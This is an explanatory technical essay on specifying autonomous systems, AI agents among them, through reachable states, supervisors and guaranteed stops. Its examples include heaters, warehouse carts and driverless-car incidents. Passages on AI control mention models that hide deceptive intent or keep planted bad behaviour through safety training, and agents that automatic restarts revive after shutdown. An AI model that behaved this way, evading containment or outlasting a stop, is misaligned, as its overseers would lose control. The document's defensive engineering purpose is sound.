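# Specifying AI control systems by their reachable states and guaranteed stop conditions

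## State machines, reachable states and guaranteed stops

An engineer can specify an autonomous system by listing the states it can be in, the transitions it may make between them, and the conditions under which it must stop, regardless of what its controller proposes. A state is the set of values, at one moment, of all the variables the specification tracks, such as a speed, the position of a valve, or whether a person has approved a payment. A transition is a single step from one state to another, caused by an event such as a button press or a sensor failure. The controller picks the next action and may be a human operator, a conventional program, or a language model that acts by calling software tools. Railways have used this approach since the nineteenth century, aviation and the process industries have their own versions, and several research groups applied it to AI agents in 2025 and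 2026.

### Transition systems

The underlying mathematical model is a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states S, a set S₀ ⊆ S of starting states, a set of events Σ, and a transition relation R. The relation is a set of triples (s, e, s′), each meaning that event e can take the system from state s to state s′.

A gas heater, for example, has three states: off, burning and leaking (gas on, no flame). It starts in off. Lighting it moves it from off to burning, and a draught that blows out the flame moves it from burning to leaking. Turning the knob moves it from burning or leaking back to off.

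A state is reachable if some sequence of possible transitions leads to it from a starting state. In his lecture *Transition systems*, Joost-Pieter Katoen writes the set of all reachable states as Reach(TS). It can be computed by starting with S₀, adding every state that is one transition away from a state already in the set, and repeating until no new states appear. For the heater, this takes two rounds and finds all three states, including the unwanted one.

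If the heater has a valve that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out, a draught takes it from burning to off, and the reachable set shrinks to those two states. Leaking is still a member of S, since it can still be described, but no run of the heater reaches it. The draught is still uncontrollable, and the designer has only changed where it leads. The model treats the valve as instantaneous. A real valve takes time to close, so a specification that has to account for the gas released in that time must include a state for it.

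### Four claims about stopping

Someone who calls a machine fail-safe may be making any of four claims, which differ in what would disprove them. In the table, a run is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by a single transition.

| Claim | For the heater | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| A bad state is unreachable | No run arrives at leaking | A finite run that ends in leaking |
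| A stop is always possible | From every reachable state, some run leads to off | A reachable state with no path to off |
| A stop always happens | Every run arrives at off sooner or later | An endless run that never arrives at off |
| The stop happens within a bound | Every run arrives at off within 60 minutes of lighting | A finite run with the gas still on in the 61st minute |

A heater on the gas mains with a working knob can always be turned off, but its owner may leave it burning forever. In the model, each passing minute is then an event that leaves the state unchanged. If the same heater runs on a gas bottle that nobody replaces, it will certainly go out, but someone who does not know how full the bottle was cannot say when. Only a timer on the gas supply guarantees that the heater will stop within a known time. The timer adds states to the model because the specification must now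 track the minutes since lighting. With a one-hour timer, the single state "burning" becomes sixty states.

A bounded stop implies an eventual stop, and an eventual stop implies a possible one, but none of them implies that the bad state is unreachable. For example, a gas heater with a one-hour timer but no valve to cut off the gas when the flame goes out will always stop on time, but it will leak gas for about 59 minutes if the flame blows out in the first minute.

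Computer scientists sort such claims into safety and liveness properties, terms Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The definitions that follow come from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). The paper treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program ends. A property is a set of such sequences, and a system has the property if the set contains all of the system's runs.

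- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that lies in P.

The requirement that the heater never leak is a safety property, because nothing the heater does later can undo a leak. The requirement that it always stop eventually is a liveness property, because a heater that has burned for a year may still go out tomorrow. Adding a time limit turns the liveness property into a safety property. If the limit is an hour, a heater still burning in the 61st minute has violated it. In practice, the limit makes violations detectable, because a finite log can show that a machine failed to stop within an hour but not that it will never stop.

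The claim that a stop is always possible fits neither definition because it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, that is, a set of runs. The mains heater can always stop, but a copy with a seized knob and a flame that no draught can reach cannot stop once lit. Every run of the seized heater is also a run of the working one, so any set that contains all the working heater's runs also contains all the seized heater's runs. No such set can therefore separate the two. The difference shows only in the graph of branching possibilities. An emergency-stop button that nobody is obliged to press guarantees only that a stop is possible.

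Many practical requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, they take the smallest safety property that contains P and the liveness property that excludes only the runs that satisfy the safety part but fail P. For instance, "the flame burns until the gas is off" splits into "the flame never goes out while the gas is on" and "the gas goes off eventually". An engineer can then prove the safety part by finding an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state, and the liveness part by finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

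A controller that never lights the heater meets all four claims in the table. More generally, a system that does nothing satisfies prohibitions and duties to stop. The software newsletter Computer Things extends this to every safety property, but "answers within ten seconds" is also a safety property, and an idle system violates it. Baheri and Wei (2026) prove a version of the result for language-model agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. Their filter decides which actions an agent may carry out in each state. A filter that permits only the action HALT reduces the risk to exactly zero, and they call it safe and useless. A specification therefore also has to explicitly require some useful work.

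### What makes a halt deterministic

A halt condition is a test on the system's state. When it is true, the system must go to a safe state, where it can remain without causing the harm in question. The halt is deterministic if it always follows from its condition, within a stated bound, whatever the controller proposes. In automata theory, "deterministic" describes a machine with at most one next state for each state and event. A deterministic halt does not require such a machine, since everything before the condition becomes true may be random and the controller may be a black box.

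Models of AI agents can combine unpredictable choices with fixed rules. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, describe an agent as a finite control program joined to a random component, such as a language model, that selects among the actions the program permits. Baheri and Wei give the controller more freedom, letting it consult the entire transcript of the task so far, change its behaviour over time and randomise. But they keep the effect of HALT fixed. From any state in which harm has not yet occurred, HALT leads with probability 1 to a safe state that the system never leaves. In one of their set-ups, a filter blocks each forbidden proposal and asks the model again. Nobody can predict whether a given model will have four proposals blocked in a row, but if it does, the system triggers HALT.

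In that work, "deterministic" describes the halt, while the overall guarantee is statistical. The authors estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm from logs and state it with a chosen level of confidence. The certainty of the halt is an assumption of the model, which the engineer has to make true by building a stop that works. Once an agent has deleted the database, the system is in an unsafe state and stays there under every action, including HALT, so the stop condition has to come true before the harm occurs.

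A halt in this sense is different from the end of a program. When a program ends, the motor it was driving may keep turning at the last commanded speed. A halted machine often needs software still running to hold the brake on and watch for a reset.

A halt in a safe state also differs from a deadlock. *Principles of Model Checking*, a standard textbook, describes a deadlock as a situation where the complete system has no transition left although at least one of its components could still continue, typically because the components are waiting for each other. The designer chose the safe state because the system can stay there harmlessly, while a deadlock freezes the system wherever it happens to be, which for a crane might be with its load above a walkway. In the graph, both may appear as a state with no way out. An automatic search for dead ends will report both, so the specification has to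 mark which ones are intended.

### Where the idea comes from, and what it is called

The method is older than computers. Bricklayers Arms Junction in England got the first mechanical interlocking in 1843, and John Saxby received the first patent for interlocking switches and signals in 1856. Steel bars connect the signaller's levers, so that pulling one lever physically blocks every other lever that would set up a conflicting movement. In 1978 Gregor von Bochmann introduced reachability analysis to check protocols, the rules by which two computers exchange messages. The analyst combines the states of both computers with the messages in transit, works out every combination that can arise, and looks for faults such as both sides waiting for a message that nobody has sent. Engineers who applied this kind of analysis to network standards such as X.21 and X.25 found that designers did not usually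 foresee everything their protocols could do. Computer security researchers used the same structure in the 1970s in the Bell–LaPadula model, which defines a secure state by who may access what. If the system starts in a secure state, and every transition from a secure state leads to another, then by induction every reachable state is secure.

"Admissibility graph" is a convenient but not an established term for the graph whose nodes are the states and whose arrows are the allowed transitions. Some recent preprints on AI agents use related words loosely and in different senses. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, defines admissibility as a function that returns true or false for each pair of a state and an action. Drawing an arrow for every "true" would give the graph. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) defines an "admissible transition relation" with six conditions, including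 that the rules in force before a step authorise every operation in it. *The Admissibility Operator* (2026) multiplies a proposed state by 1 or 0 to get the next state. There, 0 means that the system stops, although the formula read as arithmetic would send the system to zero instead of holding it where it is. Baheri and Wei call a controller "admissible" if the filter permits every action it executes. The word has an unrelated sense in graph theory, where Awofeso, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *A practical algorithm for 2-admissibility*, compute a measure of how favourable a network's structure is for fast algorithms.

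The established work goes by other names. These include transition systems and supervisory control, the theory of components that disable events so that only allowed transitions remain. Fernandez takes the distinction between events a system can prevent and events it cannot from supervisory control. Railway engineers use the term interlocking. In machine learning the usual term is shielding, after the shield, a run-time filter that lets through only the actions the specification allows in the current state.

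### The appeal for AI

Most work on AI safety tries to influence or detect what a model is disposed to do. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) objects that every such assurance depends on a property of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. It cites experiments in which deliberately planted bad behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it had reached its answer. Its alternative borrows from older engineering, where a reactor's control rods drop under gravity when active control is lost, and a relief valve opens at its threshold pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

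The corresponding step for an AI agent is to leave the model's behaviour entirely open. Moon and Varshney represent the model as an empty procedure that may return any action from a fixed list at any moment. They then prove that the surrounding software follows its policy for every possible sequence of these actions. The proof still holds if the model is deceptive or far more capable, because it already covers every sequence such a model could choose. The claim concerns what the whole system can do, regardless of what the model intends.

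Baheri and Wei add that developers replace their models every few months, so a safety argument about one model is soon out of date. A guarantee about the filter carries over to the next model without recalculation, provided the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model issued it. Many agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, already represent the agent's work as a graph of model calls, tool calls and points at which a human must approve. *Agentproof* (2026) describes how to check such graphs, including whether a step is reachable and whether it is a dead end, in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows.

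The guarantee depends on how complete and specific the list of actions is, and on whether the software controls all of them. Moon and Varshney assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified software, so the proof would not cover a forgotten network connection. If the list includes a general-purpose command line, the proof rules out little, because almost anything can follow from that one action. Moon and Varshney also exclude harms from the content of what a model writes, such as falsehood and manipulation, so an agent that may only send messages to approved addresses can still send them false information.

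## Choosing the states and the allowed transitions

The designer must define a system's states before anyone can prove that it stays out of the bad ones. For example, a driverless warehouse cart might take orders by radio and follow a route through a fire door, which it must never hit. The designer lists the hazards, chooses variables that distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones, models the door and the radio along with the cart, and marks each event as controllable (the control system can prevent it) or uncontrollable. The last step is to set the conditions, called guards, under which each controllable event may happen. The designer can write the guards by hand or have an algorithm compute them.

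### From hazards to variables

A specification has to state each hazard as a condition that is true or false at a single moment. "The cart is moving while the door is closed" is a good choice because it becomes true before the cart can hit the closed door, and a cart that never satisfies it cannot run into a closed door. "The cart hits the door" is a poor choice because the damage is done once it becomes true.

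To test this condition, the specification must track the door and the motion of the cart. Stating the hazard requires only two values for the cart, moving and still, but controlling it requires four: parked, driving, braking and stopped. Braking is separate from driving because a cart keeps rolling for a while after the command to brake. Stopped is separate from parked because a cart that has come to rest may need a check before it is ready for a new order. The door is either open or closed, and the radio link is either working or lost. The link is not part of the hazard, but losing contact is an obvious reason to make the cart stop, and a stop condition can only test what the state contains. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states.

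Each further variable multiplies the number of states. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) gives the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about ten million. A variable is worth including if a hazard, a permission or a stop condition depends on it. None depends on the load's colour, so it can be left out. Whether to include the cart's position is harder to decide. Without it, the specification forbids driving with the door closed even at the far end of the building, where the cart could do no harm. Splitting the route into "near the door" and "elsewhere" would give the cart more freedom but require 32 states.

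A measured quantity needs only as many values as the requirements distinguish. *Modeling for supervisor synthesis* (Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, 2020) describes a water tank whose level sensor reads from 0 to 100. If the pump may start only below 20 and stop only above 80, the three values low, normal and high are enough.

Sometimes the state also has to record what has already happened. *Control Synthesis using Modal Logic and Partial Bisimilarity* (van Hulst, 2016) gives the example of an airport luggage belt that jams on a suitcase. A passenger may pull the suitcase free and put it back on the belt, so the belt should not move directly after a release. In the original model, a belt that a passenger has just freed is in the same state as one that never jammed. The computed solution splits "normal operation" into two states, and the belt cannot move in the one it enters after a release.

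### The surroundings and their events

The model needs to include the door as well as the cart, because a model of the cart alone could not represent the door closing on it. Reijnen and colleagues build their model from small parts, with one state machine for each sensor, actuator and operator command. They treat changes in a sensor reading as uncontrollable events and commands to an actuator as controllable ones. Further guards link the parts that physically affect each other. In the tank, for instance, the level can rise only while the filling pump is on.

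The same division works for software. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, model a language-model agent that proposes tool calls. The calls are controllable because the program between the model and the tools can refuse them, while tool results and human decisions are uncontrollable.

The cart, the door and the radio have the following events.

| Event | Effect | Can the supervisor prevent it? |
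|---|---|---|
| Start | parked → driving | Yes |
| Brake | driving → braking | No, by design |
| Come to rest | braking → stopped | No |
| Reset | stopped → parked | Yes |
| Door closes | open → closed | Only if the door has a lock |
| Door opens | closed → open | No |
| Link fails or returns | working ↔ lost | No |

The supervisor is the component that blocks controllable events. The designer wires the brake so that nothing can block the brake command. This makes braking uncontrollable in the technical sense, even though the cart's own controller normally triggers it.

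A designer who is unsure whether the supervisor can prevent an event should mark it uncontrollable. If the supervisor could have prevented it, the only loss is that the system is restricted more than necessary. Marking an uncontrollable event as controllable is dangerous, because the supervisor will then rely on blocking something it cannot block.

The cart starts parked, with the door open and the link working. Without a supervisor, the three parts change independently and all 16 states are reachable, with 48 transitions between them. Four of these states are forbidden: driving or braking with the door closed, whether the link is working or lost.

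### When a simplified model is sound

The real warehouse has far more than 16 states, since the cart's speed and the angle of the door vary continuously. The model is an abstraction, which merges many real states into one. Let α be the function that assigns a model state to each real state r. The abstraction is sound for the hazard under these conditions:

- α maps every real starting state to a starting state of the model.
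- Whenever the real system can go from r to r′, the model has a transition from α(r) to α(r′), unless the two are the same model state.
- α maps every dangerous real state to a forbidden model state.

By induction, every real run has a counterpart in the model. If no run of the model reaches a forbidden state, no real run reaches a dangerous one.

The last condition determines how to classify borderline cases. A half-shut door can still damage the cart, so any door that isn't fully open has to count as closed. If a designer counts a half-shut door as open, a proof about the model can be correct and the cart can still drive into the door.

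The model may contain steps that the real system cannot take. For a prohibition, these extra steps lead at worst to unnecessary caution. But they can make a claim that something is always possible false for the real system, because the steps that make it possible may exist only in the model. Reijnen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models without the physical links between components can appear free of deadlocks when the real machine is not. Suppose the tank's controller waits for the water to rise before it turns on the filling pump. In a model where the level can change at any time, the water eventually rises and the pump starts. In the real tank, the water doesn't rise until the pump runs, so the pump never starts.

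Leaving out a variable forces the supervisor to treat different situations alike. If the cart had only the values "driving" and "stopped", with braking counted as "stopped", the model would let the door close as soon as the brake command went out, while the cart was still rolling. Gu and Zhu give an example from software. Their model tracks which actions an agent has taken and which approvals it has used up, so it detects a password leak if the leak requires an action that the workflow does not permit at that point, but it misses a password hidden in the arguments of a permitted call.

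If the model omits an event, the argument fails at the second condition. For example, if a worker can push the parked cart by hand, the real system can take a step that the model lacks. Gu and Zhu therefore assume that their model accurately tracks the running system and that no action or event bypasses it.

No algorithm can list everything a designer forgot, but some omissions can be detected. *The Road Ahead for Supervisor Synthesis*, by Goorden, Moormann and colleagues, presents a matrix that shows which components share a requirement. Similar components should have similar rows. In the model of a Dutch canal lock, one of four stop commands had a row unlike the other three because of a copy-and-paste error in several requirements. In other projects, engineers found missing requirements after noticing a group of components with no connection to the rest.

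Adding detail does not always fix a model that omits too much. Wonham and colleagues describe layered designs in which the upper layer uses a coarse model. If that model omits too much, the lower layer achieves less than the model predicts, but restoring the detail can make the coarse model larger than the detailed model it was meant to summarise.

### Computing the supervisor

Writing guards by hand works well for direct rules. Reijnen and colleagues found that most requirements fit a few sentence patterns, such as "the gate may only close when the traffic light shows a red aspect", which translate directly into guards. For the cart, the obvious rule is "the cart may start only when the door is open". A reviewer might well accept this rule even though it fails if the door can close by itself. The cart can start while the door is open and still be moving when the door shuts.

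Supervisory control theory provides a way to calculate such indirect routes. The standard reference is Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). Wonham and colleagues recall that a reviewer for a leading journal said finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

The theory describes a system by the sequences of events that it can produce. Let L be the set of all finite sequences that are possible without control, and let K be the part of L that the designer accepts. To keep the definition short, suppose that K also contains every beginning of each of its sequences. Then K is *controllable* if, for every sequence w in K and every uncontrollable event u,

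if wu is in L, then wu is in K.

When nobody can prevent an event, the accepted set has to include what comes after it. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham give the central theorem that a supervisor can produce exactly a nonempty behaviour K if and only if K is controllable. A state-based reading is that the supervisor can only block the events that lead to a state. It cannot delete the state itself, because a state stands for a real situation.

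The designer's first choice of K usually fails the test, and the designer then has to shrink it. Any union of controllable sets is also controllable, because a sequence from one of the sets stays in that set after any uncontrollable event. The union of all controllable subsets of K is therefore the largest controllable subset of K. A supervisor that enforces it is called *maximally permissive* because it blocks as little as the requirements allow.

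In the theory, the designer also marks some states as representing a finished task. The controlled system must be *nonblocking*, meaning that it can reach a marked state from every state it can enter. A nonblocking cart may still never finish its task, just as the heater may never be turned off even though its owner can always do so.

For a system with finitely many states, the computation works backwards from the forbidden ones.

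1. Put all forbidden states in a set B.
2. Add every state from which an uncontrollable event leads into B. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Add every state from which no path outside B leads to a marked state. If this adds anything, return to step 2.
4. If the starting state is now in B, no supervisor exists. Otherwise, block every controllable event that leads from a state outside B into B.

The procedure must end, since B can only grow and the number of states is finite. Ramadge and Wonham show that the running time is polynomial in the number of states, although that number grows exponentially with the number of components.

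Their own demonstration uses a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. Their positions can combine in 25 ways, but the computed supervisor needs only two states of its own. Once one animal leaves its starting room, the other must stay where it is, and the mouse may enter only rooms from which it can return.

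### The cart with and without a door lock

Suppose first that the fire door can close at any time and that "parked" is the marked value. Step 1 puts the four forbidden states in B. Step 2 adds the four states in which the cart is driving or braking with the door open, because one uncontrollable event, the door closing, would lead from each of them to a forbidden state. The eight parked and stopped states remain. To keep out of B, the supervisor has to block every start, so the cart never reaches the stopped states and only the four parked states are left.

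If a lock can hold the door open, closing becomes controllable, so step 2 adds nothing. The supervisor blocks starting while the door is closed and blocks closing while the cart is driving or braking.

| | Door can close at any time | Door locked open while the cart moves |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | 4 | 4 |
| States added in step 2 | 4 | 0 |
| States outside B | 8 | 12 |
| Reachable under the supervisor | 4, all parked | 12 |
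| Can the cart work? | No | Yes |

In the version with the lock, the supervisor blocks 6 of the 48 transitions. Another 12 start in forbidden states and so never occur, which leaves 30.

The cart that never moves passes every formal test, since it is always in a marked state. If the designer marks "stopped" instead, to represent a completed trip, then without the lock a parked cart has no safe path to a marked state. Step 3 puts all the parked states in B, including the starting state, and the algorithm reports that no supervisor exists. This result is more useful to the designer because it reveals a fault in the equipment that no rule for the cart can repair. With the lock, all 12 states remain under either marking.

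Gu and Zhu found the same structure in an AI agent that releases software. If an incident freezes all releases after a rollout has begun, the new version can still go live if the supervisor can't refuse any remaining step. Their calculation showed that safe deployment requires a step the supervisor can refuse after the rollout starts. Splitting the rollout into two phases adds that step, much as the lock does for the cart.

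### What blocking cannot do

The lock creates its own hazard, because a fire door that stays open does not hold back a fire. The door cannot close while the cart is driving, and the supervisor cannot make the cart stop, because in the classical theory it can only block events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds *forcible* events, which the supervisor can trigger before anything else happens. Under the paper's condition, a state is acceptable if every uncontrollable event leads to an acceptable state, or if some forcible event does and can pre-empt the others. It also gives an algorithm for the maximally permissive supervisor with forcible events.

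Without a lock on the door, forcing the cart to brake would not be enough to keep it safe. The supervisor could pre-empt the closing door by switching the cart from driving to braking, but the door could then close while the cart was still rolling, because the supervisor cannot force the cart to stop instantly. The designer would need a door that gives warning before it closes, and proof that the warning lasts longer than the braking.

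A supervisor can also block too much. If the brake command were controllable and another requirement conflicted with braking in some state, the algorithm might block the brake, because a classical specification only limits what may happen. *The Similarity Control Problem with Required Events* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the designer to specify which events must remain available in which states, and gives the conditions under which a supervisor can satisfy both these requirements and the usual limits. Wiring the brake so that nothing can block it, as in the cart, is a simpler way to protect a single event.

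All of this assumes that the supervisor observes every event. If it tracks the cart by radio from a control room, it cannot observe the cart's movements while the link is down. Wonham and colleagues report that a single best supervisor may not exist under such partial observation, because the union of two solutions may not be a solution. The 12-state result for the cart therefore depends on the supervisor having its own sensors at the door and on the cart.

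Maximal permissiveness can also be a poor measure of how little a supervisor interferes. When a supervisor blocks a machine's command, the machine does not carry it out, but a blocked language-model agent receives an error message and may try again, which takes another model call. Gu and Zhu prove that, with such retries, the maximally permissive supervisor can cause arbitrarily more interference than a stricter one that is also safe. Blocking an unpromising route early can prevent a long series of refusals later.

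### Notations

Engineers can write the same set of states and transitions in several notations, which differ in what a reader or a program can easily check.

| Notation | Easy to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat state machine | What can happen in a given state, and which states are dead ends | Whether a reaction needed everywhere has an arrow from every state |
| Statechart, with states inside states | That one stop rule covers a whole group of states | Which rule applies when inner and outer states react to the same event |
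| Extended automaton, with variables and guards | Each permission against the written requirement | Which combinations of values are reachable |
| Petri net, with marks that events consume and produce | Limits on counts and shared resources | Rules that depend on detailed data |
| Behaviour tree, which re-evaluates its branches continually | Which reaction has priority | Which states the whole system can be in |

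An event that can occur anywhere, such as an emergency stop, needs 12 arrows in a flat state machine for the cart with the door lock, but only one in a statechart, drawn from a state that encloses the others. An extended automaton makes the model even more compact. Reijnen and colleagues calculated that one of their requirements, which takes a single line as a guard, would have needed 2.8 × 10¹¹ states as an ordinary automaton.

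Petri nets suit rules about quantities. To ensure that an agent never deploys software more often than a human has approved it, Gu and Zhu add a place that holds the unused approvals. Each approval puts a mark there and each deployment removes one, so the agent cannot deploy when the place is empty. The net handles any number of approvals without listing the states, whereas a finite automaton needs an upper limit in advance. This advantage shrinks when marks carry data, such as the fingerprint of the approved version. Translating such a net into an ordinary one can make it exponentially larger, and the ordinary net's set of reachable states can be exponentially larger again.

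Behaviour trees are popular in robotics. Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026), in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, modelled 11 robot missions in four notations, including state machines and behaviour trees, and had 29 specialists review their findings. They compared what the notations can express, not how easy the result is to verify, but two of their observations matter for safety. In a behaviour tree, "failure" can mean either that an action went wrong or that a condition is not currently true. In one of their missions, a vehicle must enter a recovery mode when its thrust fails. If the recovery also fails, the tree can continue the mission as if thrust had not failed. The designer can prevent this by testing both the condition and its opposite.

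State machines keep such outcomes separate by giving each its own arrow, but the guards on those arrows can still overlap or leave cases uncovered. If two guards are true at once, the next state may depend on the software that runs the model, and if none is true, the machine may stay in its current state. For the cart, an extended automaton with three variables is small enough to check by eye. It needs one guard that lets the cart start only if the door is open, and another that lets the door close only if the cart is parked or stopped.

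## Choosing the safe state and the conditions that trigger a stop

A supervisor that can only block events cannot bring a moving cart to rest, so the specification also needs a stop. The designer must decide which state is safe and for how long, what triggers the move to it, how fast the move must be, whether the system stays there once the trigger clears, and who may restart it. These choices affect each other. For example, a slow stop needs an early trigger, and early triggers tend to cause more false stops.

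### The safe state and how long it stays safe

For the warehouse cart, the obvious safe state is standing still with the brake on. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine.

| Stop category | What the machine does | On the cart | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its motors at once | Springs clamp the brake as soon as the power goes | Nothing controls how it slows, so the load may slide off |
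| 1 | Slows down under power, then cuts the power | The motor slows the cart evenly, then the springs clamp the brake | The drive must keep working until the cart is at rest |
| 2 | Slows down under power and keeps the power on | The motor slows the cart and then holds it still | A fault in the drive can set the cart moving again |

Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts, but a cart without a spring brake would coast, so a lower category number does not always mean a safer stop. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, because someone may reach into the machine after pressing the button. Category 1 designs often include a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving, so that a faulty drive cannot delay the stop indefinitely.

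Some safe states are safe only for a limited time. If the motor holds the cart on a ramp, the cart is safe until the battery runs flat. If that takes four hours, the specification needs a further transition, well before then, to a state in which the spring brake holds the cart without power.

A design is *fail-safe* if a fault takes the system to the safe state without help from the part that failed. For example, a broken cable applies the spring brake just as a command to stop would. A *fail-operational* design keeps working after a fault, which is necessary when an immediate stop would be dangerous. Aircraft are the extreme case because they cannot stop in the air. A driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway needs working brakes and steering for perhaps another 30 seconds to reach the hard shoulder.

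That short time makes a backup very effective. If the backup steering fails on average once in 10,000 hours, its chance of failing during those 30 seconds is about one in 1.2 million. This calculation assumes that the backup was working when the main system failed and that the two fail independently. If they share a battery, one fault can disable both.

### Triggers and deadlines

Some triggers are measurements of danger, such as a door sensor that no longer reads "fully open". Others are faults the system detects in itself, or a person pressing a button. All of these fail if their signal never arrives. Designers therefore also use triggers that let the machine run only while it receives a signal, so that losing the signal stops the machine.

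A *dead-man switch* applies this to a human operator, who must keep holding a handle or pedal for the machine to run. Hand-held controls for industrial robots often have a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

A *watchdog* applies the same idea to a program or a radio link. It is a timer that triggers a stop when it runs out, unless a regular signal, called a heartbeat, resets it first. The heartbeat must depend on the work being monitored. If a separate routine sends it automatically, it will keep resetting the timer even when the main program hangs.

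Suppose the control room sends the cart a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds, and the cart brakes if none arrives for 0.5 seconds. The cart travels at 2 m/s and, when braking, slows by 1 m/s every second. In the worst case, the link fails just after a heartbeat.

- Waiting for the watchdog: 2 m/s × 0.5 s = 1 m.
- Braking: (2 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 1 m/s²) = 2 m.

The cart therefore travels up to 3 m and takes up to 2.5 seconds to stop after the link fails, ignoring any delay in the brake. A halt condition that becomes true 2 m from an obstacle is too late if the cart takes half a second to detect the condition before braking. The designer has to place the trigger far enough ahead of the harm to allow for both detection and braking. Proving that the cart always stops in time is a separate task.

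### Latching and restart

A stop *latches* if the system stays stopped after the trigger has cleared. Without a latch, a cart with a weak radio link would stop and start every few seconds, and a worker who bent down to inspect it could be in front of it when the link returned. But after each latched stop, someone has to walk across the warehouse to restart the cart. Designers may therefore latch the stop after a brake fault or a lost link, but let the cart restart by itself once a pedestrian has stepped out of its path.

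Restarting needs its own guarded transition because the events that end a stop do not show that it is safe to move. Under IEC 60204-1, releasing an emergency-stop button must not start the machine and may only make a start possible. The cart's model already has reset and start as separate events. The guard on the reset can require that the link works, that someone has found the cause of the stop, and that a person standing beside the cart has confirmed that nobody is in its way.

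The controller that caused the stop should not be able to satisfy this guard by itself. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car can begin an automatic stop after ten seconds. Once stopped, it may not move off again without manual input from the driver.

### When stopping does harm

Driving-automation standards call the target of such a stop a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may stop in its lane or drive out of traffic first. At level 4 and above, the automated system must be able to reach this condition without a human. Some risk remains because a stopped car can still be in danger or endanger others.

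A crash in San Francisco shows how much the choice of safe state depends on the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. They found that the software had mistaken the crash for a collision with the side of the car, and that it was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software's response to collisions.

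Pulling over would have been reasonable after a flat tyre, but after a collision it needed a guard requiring positive evidence that nobody was under or near the car, with "unknown" counting as "no". A specification with a single "stopped" state cannot include that guard, because it does not distinguish a car with a flat tyre from a car with a person underneath.

In the second incident, on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars did harm by standing still at junctions and blocking traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo suspended its service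 and later changed the software to account for regional power cuts.

Waiting for confirmation is a cautious rule for one car at one broken light, but it worked badly when a single cause made many cars wait at once and overloaded the staff who could release them. If staff can answer 600 requests an hour and 1,200 arrive, half the cars are still waiting at the end of the hour. A fleet's specification may therefore need a variable that a single car's would not, such as the number of cars already waiting.

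The safety of a stop depends on where and when it happens, so "stopped" may have to be several states. In the earlier model, the door can close on a cart that stops in the fire doorway, because any stopped cart is treated as harmless. Splitting "stopped" into "stopped clear of the door" and "stopped in the doorway" raises the number of states from 16 to 20. The designer forbids closing the door while the cart is stopped in the doorway, and blocks the reset until staff have moved the cart clear. With the door lock, 14 states are then reachable instead of 12.

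This still leaves a cart blocking a fire door. A better design would check the link and the battery before the cart enters the doorway. If the link fails while the cart is passing through, the cart could continue until it is clear and then stop. This rule works only if the specification also includes the cart's position while it is moving.

### What a stop means for a software agent

Ending a software agent's process may leave much of its activity running. An opinion piece in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to check whether the payment is pending, has completed or can still be stopped. According to the article, a quiet dashboard can make the problem look over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

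| What may remain | Why ending the process is not enough | What the stop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A pending payment | The bank already has the instruction | Cancel it, or record it for someone to follow up |
| A delegated task | Another agent or service is doing the work | Pass the stop on to everything the agent started |
| A scheduled job | A different program will start it later | Remove or suspend it |
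| A live credential | Anything that holds a copy can still use it | Revoke it, or make the services refuse it |
| The agent itself | Server software often restarts a crashed program | Disable the automatic restart |

The last row differs from the usual watchdog, which stops a machine when its heartbeat is missing. On a server, a missing heartbeat usually causes a restart, because the operator wants the service to stay available. If an operator ends an agent's process without changing the restart setting, the agent may be running again seconds later.

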